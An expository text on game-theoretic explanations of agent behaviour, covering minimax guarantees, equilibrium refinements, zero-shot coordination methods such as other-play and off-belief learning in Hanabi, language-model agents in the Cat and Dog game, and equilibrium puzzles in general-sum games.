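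Game theorists have proposed ways to choose among minimax strategies. Miltersen and Sørensen describe a procedure due to Dresher that considers only the opponent's actions that no equilibrium uses, and finds the minimax strategies with the highest guaranteed payoff against those actions. It repeats this until no further mistakes can be punished. In the three-row game, the only such action is c3, so the procedure selects the mixture of U and D. In parsimonious penny matching, it selects the strategy in which Alice guesses heads and tails equally often, which earns her half a penny on average if Bob hides a penny. Both choices depend on an assumption about which mistakes matter, in addition to the rules of the game.

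Algorithms that compute equilibria also select different ones in practice. *Which Nash Equilibrium?* (2026) froze the strategies that different algorithms had found and tested them against opponents that fold or call too often. In Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, the more random of two equilibrium strategies did better against all 25 deviations tested, though the two tied against an equilibrium opponent. In two games defined by payoff tables, the strategy from an algorithm called CFR+ did better against 17 of 25 deviations, and the one from R-NaD did better against the rest. The paper describes the differences as modest in absolute size, but they mean that "it plays a minimax strategy" may not explain why an agent plays one such strategy instead of another, and the explanation may have to refer to the algorithm.

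### Which claims transfer

A minimax strategy's guarantee holds against every opponent. The guarantee is for the average payoff, so the agent can still lose any single game. In the two-row game, an agent playing the mixture loses 1 whenever it plays U against c2. The floor can also be negative. In the same game, the column player's minimax strategy guarantees an average payoff of at least −0.2, limiting the average loss to 0.2.

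The reason "it mixes so as not to be exploited" also applies whoever the opponent is. An opponent who knew that the agent always played U, or always played D, could hold it to −1, while the mixture guarantees an expected payoff of 0.2. This comparison covers everything an opponent could do, so it holds even against one who always plays c1 and would never have exploited the agent.

By contrast, saying that U is the best reply doesn't explain why the agent plays U with probability 0.4. Against the column player's equilibrium strategy, U and D both earn 0.2, so every mixture of them is a best reply. The proportions make sense only given what other opponents could do to a player who mixed differently. In general-sum games, the reason for mixing can be different. Even in this zero-sum game, the explanation covers only what the mixture achieves. The theorem provides no evidence about whether anything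 inside the network represents the threat of exploitation.

Claims about the size of a win do not transfer from one opponent to another. The mixture earns 1.2 on average against an opponent who always plays c3 and 0.2 against one who always plays c2. Claims about how a game typically unfolds do not transfer either. An agent whose poker hands usually end with the opponent folding may see many more showdowns against an opponent that calls too often, even though the agent's policy is the same. The claim that a policy is the best reply to the current opponent also does not transfer, as the opponent who always plays c1 shows.

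When a poker opponent knows the bettor's policy, its own cards and the betting so far, the probability that the bettor has a strong hand depends only on the deal and the bettor's policy, because the opponent's action probabilities cancel out. An explanation of what a bet reveals after a given history therefore holds for any opponent, and the same is true of a hint in Hanabi. In both games, an explanation of how the other player responds does not transfer. But misreading a hint in Hanabi can lose points for the whole team, while misreading a bet in two-player poker cannot push an equilibrium opponent below its payoff floor.

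### Bad play after an opponent's error

An equilibrium strategy may not play well in every position. In *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games*, Miltersen and Sørensen illustrate this with the game Guess-the-Ace. A dealer shuffles a standard 52-card deck. Player I can end the game without paying anything, or offer Player II $1,000 for correctly saying whether the top card is the ace of spades. Player I should never make the offer. If it does, Player II should say no, which is right 51 times out of 52. Yet when the researchers used the game theory program Gambit to compute an equilibrium, its strategy for Player II was to say yes every time.

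This is still an equilibrium strategy. The value of the game is 0, and Player II cannot lose money whatever it says. If Player I mistakenly makes the offer, Player II wins about $19 on average instead of about $981, both above the floor. The same reasoning applies to any two-player zero-sum game. An opponent who makes a mistake on purpose is following another strategy $y$, and $u(x^*, y) \ge v$ still holds. The agent can waste what it gained from an opponent's mistake by playing poorly afterward, but the opponent cannot use this to push the agent's average payoff below $v$.

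Farina, Gatti and Sandholm describe this as a known weakness of equilibrium strategies, which need not be rational in situations that the strategies never reach. But the strange play can also occur in situations that arise in normal play. Miltersen and Sørensen added a single raise to Kuhn's three-card poker, and Gambit computed an equilibrium in which Player I sometimes holds the ace, checks, and then faces a bet. Player II makes this bet as a bluff a third of the time when it holds the queen. Raising carries no risk for Player I, because the ace is the highest card, but its strategy is only to call. Only calling does not lower the floor, because a sensible opponent would fold to the raise, but it gives up a chance to win more from a careless one.

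Researchers have therefore developed *refinements* of equilibrium, which add requirements for how a strategy handles mistakes. Farina and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for finding equilibria that allow for small errors by players. But refinements differ in which mistakes they cover. In *Computing Proper Equilibria of Zero-Sum Games*, Miltersen and Sørensen describe a version of penny matching in which Bob may openly give Alice an extra penny before she guesses. In one strategy, Alice guesses at random if she gets no gift and always guesses heads if she does. If Bob gives her the penny and hides tails, he loses 1 penny, whereas he would lose 1.5 on average if she guessed at random. This strategy satisfies quasi-perfection, a standard refinement, but not properness, a stricter one.

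Some recent equilibrium refinements make different assumptions about the players. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) describes one that treats one player as perfectly rational. *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (2022) proposes another that focuses on mistakes the other player can see. An explanation that an agent takes advantage of mistakes therefore needs to specify which mistakes, and playing an equilibrium strategy is not enough evidence for it.

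### Does a floor explain enough?

Kjeldsen reports that critics have called the minimax solution too defensive because it is the best a player can do in the worst case. A similar objection applies to explanations that rely on the payoff floor. If an agent usually wins by far more than its floor, most of its success must come from something else, so the floor seems to explain little.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) includes a small game tree that can illustrate the objection. An AI player chooses a branch where it expects a reward of 3, because it assumes its human opponent will reply optimally. The human makes a mistake and the AI gets 7. The explanation that the AI's choice secures 3 is true, but it accounts for less than half of the result.

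The payoff of a minimax strategy against any opponent can be divided into two parts:

$$u(x^*, y) = v + \big(u(x^*, y) - v\big).$$

The part in brackets is never negative, but its size depends on the opponent. In the game tree it is 4. For the mixture of U and D it is 1 against an opponent who always plays c3 and 0 against one who always plays c1. Its size also depends on which minimax strategy the agent plays, since an agent that always plays M never earns more than 0.2. The objection is therefore right about margins, since explaining a large win requires evidence about the opponent's mistakes and how this particular policy responds to them.

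The floor also explains why a policy does not collapse when it meets an opponent unlike any in its training. Carroll and colleagues suggest that agents trained only with other AI agents can still do well against human experts in games such as Go because those games are competitive. An unfamiliar opponent's mistakes may raise a minimax policy's payoff but cannot bring it below the value of the game. The floor covers all opponents that the agent has never met, whereas a record of past margins could not support a claim about them.

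A record of large wins is not good evidence that a policy has this floor. Against an opponent who always plays c3, an agent that always plays U earns 3 on average, more than twice what the minimax mixture earns. But an opponent who switches to c2 will beat it every time. To find out whether a policy is safe, researchers have to look for the opponent that does best against it, which may be nothing like the agent's usual opponents.

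## Common-payoff games: behaviour that makes sense only with a matching partner

In Carroll and colleagues' zero-sum game tree, a human opponent's mistake raised the AI's reward from the expected 3 to 7. In their second tree, the AI and the human share one reward. The AI goes left because it expects the human to take the branch that gives them both 8. The human takes the other branch, and both get 1, the lowest reward in the tree.

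The definition of equilibrium explains the difference. Suppose an agent's strategy $x$ and the other player's strategy $y$ form an equilibrium, and write $u$ for the agent's expected payoff. Since $y$ is a best response to $x$, the other player cannot gain by switching to some other $y'$. In a zero-sum game, this means the switch cannot hurt the agent. In a common-payoff game the two players' payoffs are the same, so it means the switch cannot help the agent:

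$$u(x, y') \le u(x, y) \quad \text{for every } y'.$$

The equilibrium payoff is therefore the least an agent can earn against a new opponent in a two-player zero-sum game, but the most it can earn with a new partner in a common-payoff game. How much it can lose with a new partner depends on the game. Agents in the pathfind gridworld lost only about 2% of their reward when they were paired with partners from another training run, while self-play agents in Hanabi lost almost all of theirs.

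### Ten levers

Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game for two strangers. Each chooses one of ten levers without communicating, and both receive a payoff only if they choose the same one. The payoff is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

Both players pulling the same lever is an equilibrium, whichever lever it is. Agents that train together by self-play settle at random on one of the nine levers that pay 1. If two strangers each pick one of those nine at random, they match one time in nine and earn about 0.11 on average. If both pull the tenth lever, they earn 0.9, and they can both identify it from the payoffs alone because no other lever pays that amount. In 30 runs of the experiment, self-play agents earned 1 with their training partners and failed to coordinate with agents from other runs. Hu and colleagues point out that pulling the tenth lever is the only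 policy that a method maximising self-play payoff would never choose.

*Equilibrium selection* is the process by which players settle on one of several equilibria. People often use labels to do this. If the levers were numbered, two strangers might both pull number 1, just as two friends who lose each other in New York might both go to the same landmark. Hu and colleagues' *zero-shot coordination* problem rules out such labels. Designers may agree on a training method in advance, but their agents train separately and must play well together the first time they meet.

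Suppose a self-play agent has learned to pull lever 7. It pulls that lever rather than another because its training partner pulls it too. The lever's payoff of 1 is a poor explanation, since eight other levers pay the same. An agent might instead pull the tenth lever because it is the only one of its kind. That explanation refers to the rules of the game, but it also assumes that the partner reasons the same way. If the partner always pulls lever 7, an agent that pulls the tenth lever earns nothing.

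A player that chooses each of the nine levers with probability 9/91 and the tenth with probability 10/91 earns 9/91 on average, or about 0.099, whatever its partner does. No strategy guarantees more. So this game also has a guaranteed payoff, but it is about a tenth of what a matched pair earns and explains almost nothing about how such a pair plays.

### Other-play

Hu and colleagues propose a training method called *other-play*, which looks for policies that do not depend on an arbitrary choice between equivalent options. It uses the *symmetries* of a game, which are relabellings of its states, actions and observations that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, the symmetries are the ways of reordering the nine levers that pay 1. If $\Phi$ is the set of symmetries and $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the partner's policy after the relabelling $\phi$, other-play chooses

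$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\, J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)).$$

Self-play maximises the score $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$ with one particular partner, while other-play maximises the equally weighted average score over all relabelled versions of that partner.

Let a policy in the lever game pull the tenth lever with probability $r$ and one of the other nine with probability $1 - r$. Relabelling spreads the partner's $1 - r$ evenly over the nine levers, whichever of them it prefers, so the average payoff is

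$$0.9\,r^2 + \frac{(1-r)^2}{9}.$$

The expected payoff is 0.11 at $r = 0$, 0.9 at $r = 1$, and below 0.9 in between. Agreeing on lever 7 would gain a pair nothing, because the relabelled partner pulls lever 7 only one time in nine. In the experiment, other-play agents earned 0.9 both with their training partners and with agents from other runs.

In Hanabi, the symmetries are the 120 ways to permute the five colours. During training, each agent sees the cards through its own random permutation, so a hint that one agent gives as "red" may reach its partner as "blue". The hint still applies to the same number of cards in the same positions. A convention such as "red means discard your first card" therefore fails in training, and the agents have no reason to learn it.

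Hu and colleagues tested this on four training methods. The first was the self-play method whose agents scored so badly with one another. The second added other-play, the third added a task in which the network predicts whether each of its cards is playable, and the fourth added both. They trained twelve agents with each method, using networks of varying complexity.

| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with other agents from the same method |
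|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-play barely lowered the agents' scores with their own partners and greatly raised their scores with others. But card prediction alone raised scores with others slightly more, so colour symmetry was not the only source of the mismatch. Hu and colleagues think the prediction task encourages agents to act on the literal information in the hints. Among other-play agents trained without card prediction, those with the simplest networks worked together almost perfectly, and different strategies emerged as the networks grew more complex.

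Twenty members of a board game club also each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a strong self-play agent, without being told anything about either. The teams averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Each deck was played once with each agent, by different people, and the other-play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two. The same self-play agent had scored well in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in seed, but that did not make it a good partner for people.

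The benefit of other-play seems to depend on the rest of the training. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, added it to three self-play methods for Hanabi, and the average cross-play score fell each time. With the method that Hu and colleagues used, the score fell from 14.12 to 11.35. The other two drops were small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Yu and colleagues trained agents that differed only in seed, which may be why their self-play agents started so far above 2.52. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) reports that after ordinary self-play, its agent, R3D2, scored about as well with agents from other seeds as with itself. That comparison used only three seeds per method, but it is evidence that self-play does not always produce private conventions.

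### What a table of responses describes

Hu and colleagues built their tables of hints and responses from 1,000 self-play games per agent. A row might represent a hint of the fifth colour, and a column discarding the first card. If the number where they meet is high, a reader would naturally conclude that the hint means "discard your first card".

But this number depends on two policies. For a hint $m$ and a response $a$, it is

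$$P(a \mid m) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid m)\, \pi_{\text{receiver}}(a \mid \tau),$$

where $\tau$ is what the receiver has observed and done so far, including the hint. The receiver's policy determines how it responds after each history. The sender's policy helps determine which histories the hint arrives in, which is the factor $P(\tau \mid m)$.

Suppose a receiver plays a card hinted as red if it is the newest card in its hand, and otherwise discards. If 90% of its partner's red hints are about the newest card, the table shows that a red hint leads to a play 90% of the time. If another partner's share is 30%, so is the figure in the table, although the receiver's policy is the same. Both "red means play" and the percentage therefore describe the pair. A claim about the receiver alone has to specify the history, as in "after a red hint about its newest card, it plays that card."

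In self-play, one policy occupies both seats, so it is easy to mistake a fact about the pair for a fact about the agent. To avoid this, Hu and colleagues compared an agent's table with that of its worst partner, and found that the two disagreed about a colour hint. The tables also showed that other-play agents mostly used colour hints to tell the partner to save a card, or to clarify which card a later rank hint referred to. But one agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Other-play left this rule in place because the rule treats all colours alike, so permuting the colours does not disturb it.

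Silence can also have a meaning that depends on the partner. Bard and colleagues note that if players share a convention for signalling in certain situations, the partner can infer from a missing signal that no such situation has arisen. A player whose partner does not follow the convention will make this inference wrongly, and a table of responses to hints will not show the error.

Yu and colleagues measured how an agent's score varies with the similarity between its new partner and its training partner. They defined similarity as the probability that the two partners would choose the same action after the same history, averaged over the histories that arise when the agent plays with the new partner. They trained 30 self-play agents, ten with each of three methods, and ran all 900 pairings for 10,000 games each. The correlation between similarity and score was between 0.874 and 0.905, depending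 on the method. This doesn't establish causation, but it is what one would expect if an agent's success depends on a partner that acts like its old one. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium player's guaranteed minimum payoff doesn't depend on whether its opponent resembles the one it trained with.

### Off-belief learning

An agent can also avoid arbitrary meanings by changing how it interprets its partner's past actions. In an example from *Off-Belief Learning*, a partner hints that a card is green. The rules guarantee that the card is green. The hint also means "playable" if the partners have agreed to hint a card's colour only when it is playable.

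*Off-belief learning* trains a policy $\pi_1$ on the assumption that everyone chose their past actions with a fixed policy $\pi_0$ and will choose their future actions with $\pi_1$. An agent with history $\tau^i$ values its position as

$$V(\tau^i) = \sum_{\tau} \Pr(\tau \mid \tau^i, \pi_0)\; V^{\pi_1}(\tau).$$

Here $\tau$ is a full course of play, including the cards the agent cannot see. $\Pr(\tau \mid \tau^i, \pi_0)$ is the probability of $\tau$ given the agent's history $\tau^i$, if everyone has played $\pi_0$ so far. $V^{\pi_1}(\tau)$ is the expected score if everyone plays $\pi_1$ from then on.

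In the basic version, $\pi_0$ chooses actions at random. Suppose a quarter of the green cards the agent could be holding are playable. A random partner is as likely to hint green when the card is playable as when it is not, so after the hint the agent gives the card a one-in-four chance of being playable. A self-play agent whose partner hints only playable cards would put the chance at 1. The off-belief agent still learns to give useful hints, because it expects its partner to act on their literal content. An agent trained simply as a best response to a random partner would not learn to do this, because it would expect the partner to ignore its hints.

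*Off-Belief Learning* also proves that there is exactly one $\pi_1$ for a given $\pi_0$ and a fixed amount of randomness in how the agent chooses between actions. The agent's beliefs come from $\pi_0$, which does not change, so they determine how good each action is on the last turn. That determines the agent's choice on that turn, which determines how good each action is on the turn before, and so on back to the start. In self-play, by contrast, the partner can play because a hint means "play", but the hint has that meaning because the partner responds by playing, so another run could settle on a different meaning.

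Separate training runs should therefore produce compatible agents, even without being given the game's symmetries. The designers have to agree on $\pi_0$, but any $\pi_0$ that ignores private information leads to the same beliefs and the same $\pi_1$. In Hanabi, agents that relied only on literal information scored 20.92 in self-play. Agents that use conventions score around 24, so conventions seem to add roughly three points, although the training methods also differ.

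Designers can recover some of that difference by repeating the procedure. A level 2 agent interprets past actions as if a level 1 agent had taken them, a level 3 agent as if a level 2 agent had, and so on. If a partner avoids a move that looks good, a level 2 agent can infer that the partner sees something wrong with it. That inference depends on the partner having a sensible policy, but not on an arbitrary code.

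Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, used these levels to measure conventions directly. For each card played, they computed the probability that the play would fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. They then subtracted the actual failure rate. At level 1, plays failed 1.57 percentage points less often than expected from the literal information. The difference was 21.68 points at level 5 and 26.16 points in 425 games from an online community of human players.

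The people had a larger gap than the level 5 agents but scored lower, averaging 18.52 points per game compared with 24.16. Most of the difference in the gap came from hints that point to a card other than the ones they touch. After colour hints of this kind, human plays beat the literal prediction by 61.3 percentage points, compared with 13.7 for level 5 agents. The community publishes and teaches its conventions, so the result may not apply to people who have never studied them.

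The researchers also prevented agents from playing cards in the situations where the gap was largest. Blocking plays in several of these situations together lowered the score by 1.84 points more than blocking equally frequent plays at random. The reductions from blocking the situations one at a time, measured the same way, added up to only 0.77. When one situation was blocked, some of the plays reappeared in others. An explanation that attributes a convention to a single hint may therefore understate how much a pair relies on conventions, because the pair can convey the same information in other ways.

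### Language models and the Cat and Dog game

Unlike these agents, language-model agents read a description of the game in words and can reason about it before acting. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) tested whether this helps them coordinate with other models. Much of its analysis uses Cat and Dog, a game from *Off-Belief Learning*.

Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob is on the other side of a wall. Alice can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off, and neither choice affects the reward. She can instead remove the wall, which subtracts 5 from the shared reward, or end the game for a shared reward of 1. If she doesn't end the game, Bob either guesses the animal, for a shared reward of 10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or takes a guaranteed shared reward of 0.5.

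The players earn 10 if "light on" means the same animal to both, whether cat or dog, and lose 10 if they disagree. Two strangers who each pick one of these conventions at random average 0, while removing the wall and guessing correctly earns 10 − 5 = 5. Off-belief learning finds this solution because a Bob who thinks the light is random expects 0 from a guess and takes 0.5 instead, so Alice does best to remove the wall. Other-play finds it too, because swapping the cat and the dog leaves the game unchanged.

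The models were told that their partners might be different models and that they should aim for a high cross-play score, but many of them still signalled. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, acknowledged in its written reasoning that there was no inherent reason to prefer one convention, but argued that turning a light on usually corresponds to the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, reasoned that the "natural convention" was that a light means a dog. It guessed wrong and had not considered taking the safe reward.

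Hayler and colleagues also asked models to write a program that plays both roles, then paired one program's Alice with another's Bob. The scores below are for Cat and Dog.

| Model | Program with itself | Two programs by the same model | With other models' programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
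| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |

The middle column is based on only three pairs of programs per model, so its exact values mean little. But as with the self-play agents in Hanabi, every model wrote programs that worked well with themselves, and no model's programs averaged anywhere near 5 with other models' programs. Gemini's programs were also consistent with one another, so someone who tested only Gemini could easily conclude that "light on" simply means "cat".

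If a model had a stable sense of which convention was natural, it should do well when it knows that its partner is a copy of itself. Hayler and colleagues tested this by adding that information to the prompt. GPT-5.2 then removed the wall in about 5% of cases, down from about 75%. But it turned on the light no matter which animal it saw, which gave Bob no information. The added information led the model to act as if it shared a convention with its partner, but did not give it one.

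The GPT models removed the wall more often when the researchers replaced "light on" and "light off" with a red light and a blue light. Translating the game into German also changed some models' choices. The payoffs were the same in every version, so "it removes the wall because that is the safe option" doesn't fully explain the behaviour of a model that stops removing it when the labels change.

Newer models did not reliably do better. Hayler and colleagues tested three of them as Alice, with different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. The table shows how often each removed the wall.

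| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

More reasoning helped Claude Opus 5 a great deal, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. The much smaller Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think nearly always removed it.

A short shared instruction, which Hayler and colleagues call a *coordination-friendly definition*, did help. It told the models to avoid any action that relied on a signalling convention that could be swapped for an equivalent one, or on an assignment of roles that could be flipped. This is close to other-play expressed in words. The researchers tested it on all sixteen combinations of Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 in the two roles. Average scores ranged from −1 to 7 without the instruction, but every combination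 averaged exactly 5 with it. Each combination played only five games, but the scores with the instruction did not vary at all.

The instruction can also make models too cautious. In a ten-round version of the game, partners have time to establish a convention and then use it. Copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 82.71 points in this version without the instruction but only 50 with it, the same score they would get by always taking the safe option. For models that wrote programs, the instruction narrowed the gap between self-play and cross-play in only two of the games tested, one of which was Cat and Dog.

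### Which claims transfer

Alice's options in Cat and Dog show that whether a guarantee holds depends on the set of partners. The table gives her lowest possible payoff from each option.

| Alice's choice | Any Bob at all | Any Bob who correctly names an animal he can see | A Bob who also shares her convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the game | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove the wall | −15 | 5 | 5 |
| Signal with the light | −10 | −10 | 10 |

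If Alice knows nothing about Bob, the highest payoff she can guarantee is 1. Removing the wall is safe only if Bob responds sensibly to what he sees, because they lose 15 in total if he sees a cat and guesses "dog". But this assumption is much weaker than a shared code for the light, and it holds for any partner who understands the rules and wants a high score. The explanation of why Alice removes the wall therefore applies to all of those partners, unlike the explanation of why she turns on the light.

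In Hanabi, what a player can infer from a hint may depend on who gave it. The rules forbid false hints, so a player told that a card is green can believe it whoever the partner is, but can infer that the card is playable only if the partner hints in a particular way. At level 1 of off-belief learning, an agent relies only on claims that are true whoever gave the hint, so how it interprets a hint can be explained without mentioning its training partner. Its score still depends on the partner, who may ignore its hints or play badly.

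Some arbitrary conventions hold across a large group. When Fukushima and Puphal repeated their analysis on 1,858 other games from the same online community, the situations in which people relied on conventions were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.97. Language models can share conventions too. In a small card game with two equally good codes and a safe option worth 8, programs written by different models averaged 9.53 with one another, because most independently matched letters to numbers in alphabetical order. A claim about what a signal means can transfer within such a group, but the explanation has to mention what its members have in common. Alphabetical order would not have been enough in Cat and Dog, because "cat" comes before "dog" in English but *Hund* comes before *Katze* in German.

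Training methods that remove arbitrary conventions also make assumptions about the partner. Other-play needs a list of the game's symmetries, which are obvious in Hanabi but computationally hard to find in general (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022, *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*). *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes how to learn relabellings from their effect on the expected score. In Hanabi, agents trained with 11 learned relabellings did better in cross-play than agents given all 120 colour permutations.

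Even with the right list, other-play can leave a choice open. In a game with three levers, two players score only if they pull the same one, and one lever pays 0.5 while the other two pay 1. If both players pull the 0.5 lever, they earn 0.5. If both choose at random between the other two, they also earn 0.5 on average, because they match half the time. Other-play rates these policies equally, but an agent that learned one earns nothing with an agent that learned the other. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, prove that such ties keep other-play from being optimal when players share a learning method but no labels. Adding a tie-breaking rule solves the problem as they define it. But zero-shot coordination was supposed to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking, so they conclude that the definition does not capture the goal.

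Other-play also cannot remove a convention that is not based on a symmetry. Cui and colleagues trained an other-play agent that nearly always hinted a card's rank to signal that the card was playable. If the red 1 and 2 were on the table and its partner drew the red 3, the agent would hint "3", and the partner would play the card, assuming it was red. They also produced an agent that signalled playable cards with colour hints instead, by rewarding those hints early in training. Relabelling the colours cannot turn one convention into the other.

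Finally, the partner has to follow a compatible rule. Hu and colleagues designed other-play for partners whose training also aimed at zero-shot coordination. In the lever game, two other-play agents earn 0.9 together, but an other-play agent paired with any of the self-play agents earns 0, because the self-play agents never pull the tenth lever.

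## General-sum games: when the reason for an action lies in the other player's payoffs

Self-play agents fail with strangers in the lever game because it has many equilibria. If a game has only one equilibrium, any two agents that have reached it will play compatible strategies. But having only one equilibrium doesn't by itself protect an agent against co-players that haven't reached it. In such a game, an agent may also play a strategy for reasons that have nothing to do with its own payoffs.

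### One equilibrium and no floor

In the following game, the row player chooses top or bottom and the column player chooses left or right.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 3 | 1, 0 |

In every cell, one player would gain by switching, so the game has no pure-strategy equilibrium. Let the row player choose top with probability $p$ and the column player choose left with probability $q$. The row player's expected payoff is $2q$ from top and $1-q$ from bottom. The column player's is $3(1-p)$ from left and $p$ from right.

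A player mixes two actions in equilibrium only if both are best responses. *Lecture 14* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2001) proves this for all finite games. Here that means $2q = 1-q$ and $3(1-p) = p$, so $q = 1/3$ and $p = 3/4$. This is the only equilibrium, and in it the row player earns 2/3 and the column player earns 3/4.

| Row player's strategy | Against left | Against right | Against the equilibrium mix | Worst case |
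|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium: top with probability 3/4 | 3/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| Minimax: top with probability 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Always top | 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |

If the row player plays its equilibrium strategy, the column player earns 3/4 from either left or right. The column player can therefore switch to always playing right without lowering its own payoff. This cuts the row player's payoff from 2/3 to 1/4, even if the column player makes no mistake and intends no harm. Switching to always playing left would instead raise the row player's payoff to 3/2. Such a switch can hurt or help an equilibrium player in a general-sum game, but it cannot hurt one in a zero-sum game or help one in a common-payoff game.

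### Why three quarters?

Suppose someone asks why an agent in this game plays top three quarters of the time. To see what the answer depends on, replace the column player's payoff of 3 with some positive number $k$. The column player is then indifferent between left and right when $k(1-p) = p$, so the row player's equilibrium strategy is

$$p = \frac{k}{k+1}.$$

This gives 3/4 for $k = 3$, 1/2 for $k = 1$, and 9/10 for $k = 9$. The row player's payoffs are the same in all three cases, and so is its equilibrium payoff of 2/3. Its payoffs of 2 and 1 don't appear in the formula, but they determine how the column player mixes.

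The row player's probability is three quarters because the column player gets 3 in one cell and 1 in another. A method that used only the row player's rewards could not recover this explanation, however well it predicted the row player's actions.

In a zero-sum game, the column player's payoffs still determine the row player's mix, but they are the row player's own payoffs with the sign changed. If the column player above got −2 at top left, −1 at bottom right and 0 elsewhere, it would be indifferent when $-2p = -(1-p)$, or $p = 1/3$. The row player's minimax strategy solves the same equation. The row player's own payoffs are therefore enough to explain its mix in a zero-sum game.

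Two agents can play the same mixed strategy for different reasons. In a zero-sum game where the row player gets 1 at top left, 3 at bottom right and 0 elsewhere, the row player's minimax strategy is to play top with probability 3/4, which guarantees an expected payoff of 3/4. An agent from the general-sum game would have the same policy. The zero-sum agent mixes this way to protect its own payoff, a reason that holds against any opponent. The general-sum agent's mix doesn't protect its payoff in this way, and the reason for it disappears if the column player's payoffs change.

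### Aumann and Maschler's puzzle

When the column player uses its equilibrium mix, top and bottom give the row player the same expected payoff, 2/3. The row player's equilibrium and minimax strategies therefore both average 2/3 against that mix, and no strategy can guarantee more. But the minimax strategy guarantees an average of 2/3, while the equilibrium strategy may average only 1/4 if the column player plays differently, so it is hard to see why the row player should risk using it.

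Aumann and Maschler (1972), in *Some thoughts on the minimax principle*, raised this puzzle in a paper mostly about zero-sum games. Ismail (2014), in *Maximin equilibrium*, gives a game that is strategically equivalent to theirs:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 5, 1 | 1, 5 |
| **b** | 1, 13 | 5, 1 |

The column player's payoffs become those of the earlier game after subtracting 1 and dividing by 4. The row player's payoffs differ from the earlier ones even after rescaling, but in equilibrium it still plays its first action with probability 3/4. This strategy earns the row player an average of 3 in equilibrium, but only 2 if the column player always plays b. The row player can guarantee an average of 3 by choosing each action half the time.

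According to Ismail, the game theorist John Harsanyi argued in 1966 that players should use their minimax strategies in such games. Aumann and Maschler did not know what to recommend, though they thought minimax strategies seemed preferable.

The objection to minimax is that it is inconsistent as a description of two players who understand each other. In the first game, a column player who expects the row player to play top with probability 1/3 earns 2 from left and 1/3 from right, so it will play left. The row player would then do better to play top every time and earn 2. The row player is still guaranteed 2/3 under minimax, but has no reason to settle for it if it knows how the column player will respond.

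The case for equilibrium also has a gap. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, observes that each player has reason to play its part of an equilibrium only if it believes the other will do likewise. He calls this consistent but hardly compelling. The argument is weaker still in the first game, because every strategy in the table above earns the row player 2/3 against the equilibrium mix. Even if it is sure that the column player will play its part, the row player has no positive reason to play 3/4.

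Ismail also shows that adding one action to the game can make minimax unappealing. He gives both players a third action, "trick". A player who chooses it gets 0, and the other player loses a small amount unless it also chose "trick". The old actions no longer guarantee even 0, so the new minimax strategy is to play "trick", which guarantees exactly 0. The old equilibrium, with payoffs of 3 and 4, is still an equilibrium. A column player who expected it would never choose "trick", because it would get 0 instead of 4. Ismail concludes that if the players know each other to be rational, in the sense that each deviates only when it benefits from doing so, they can ignore the possibility that the other will play "trick" and keep their old guarantees. So outside zero-sum games, a worst-case guarantee over all co-players may be too weak to be useful, and a better one needs an assumption about what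 the co-player wants.

### What a mixed strategy describes

The puzzle is partly about what "top with probability 3/4" means. Traditionally, it means that the player deliberately randomises, for instance by spinning a wheel. Aumann objects that in equilibrium a player has no need of its own to randomise and does so only to keep the others from deviating.

Deliberate randomising makes more sense when the other player can find out the probabilities. Suppose the row player can commit to a mix and announce it. If it announces a probability of top slightly below 3/4, the column player's best response is left, and the row player earns almost 3/2. If the probability is slightly above 3/4, the best response is right, and the row player earns less than 1/4. Announcing first is never an advantage in a zero-sum game, but here it can more than double the row player's payoff. Osborne and Rubinstein make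 a similar point about tax authorities, which audit taxpayers at random and want them to know it. The authorities care how often they audit, whereas a player in a mixed equilibrium would be indifferent.

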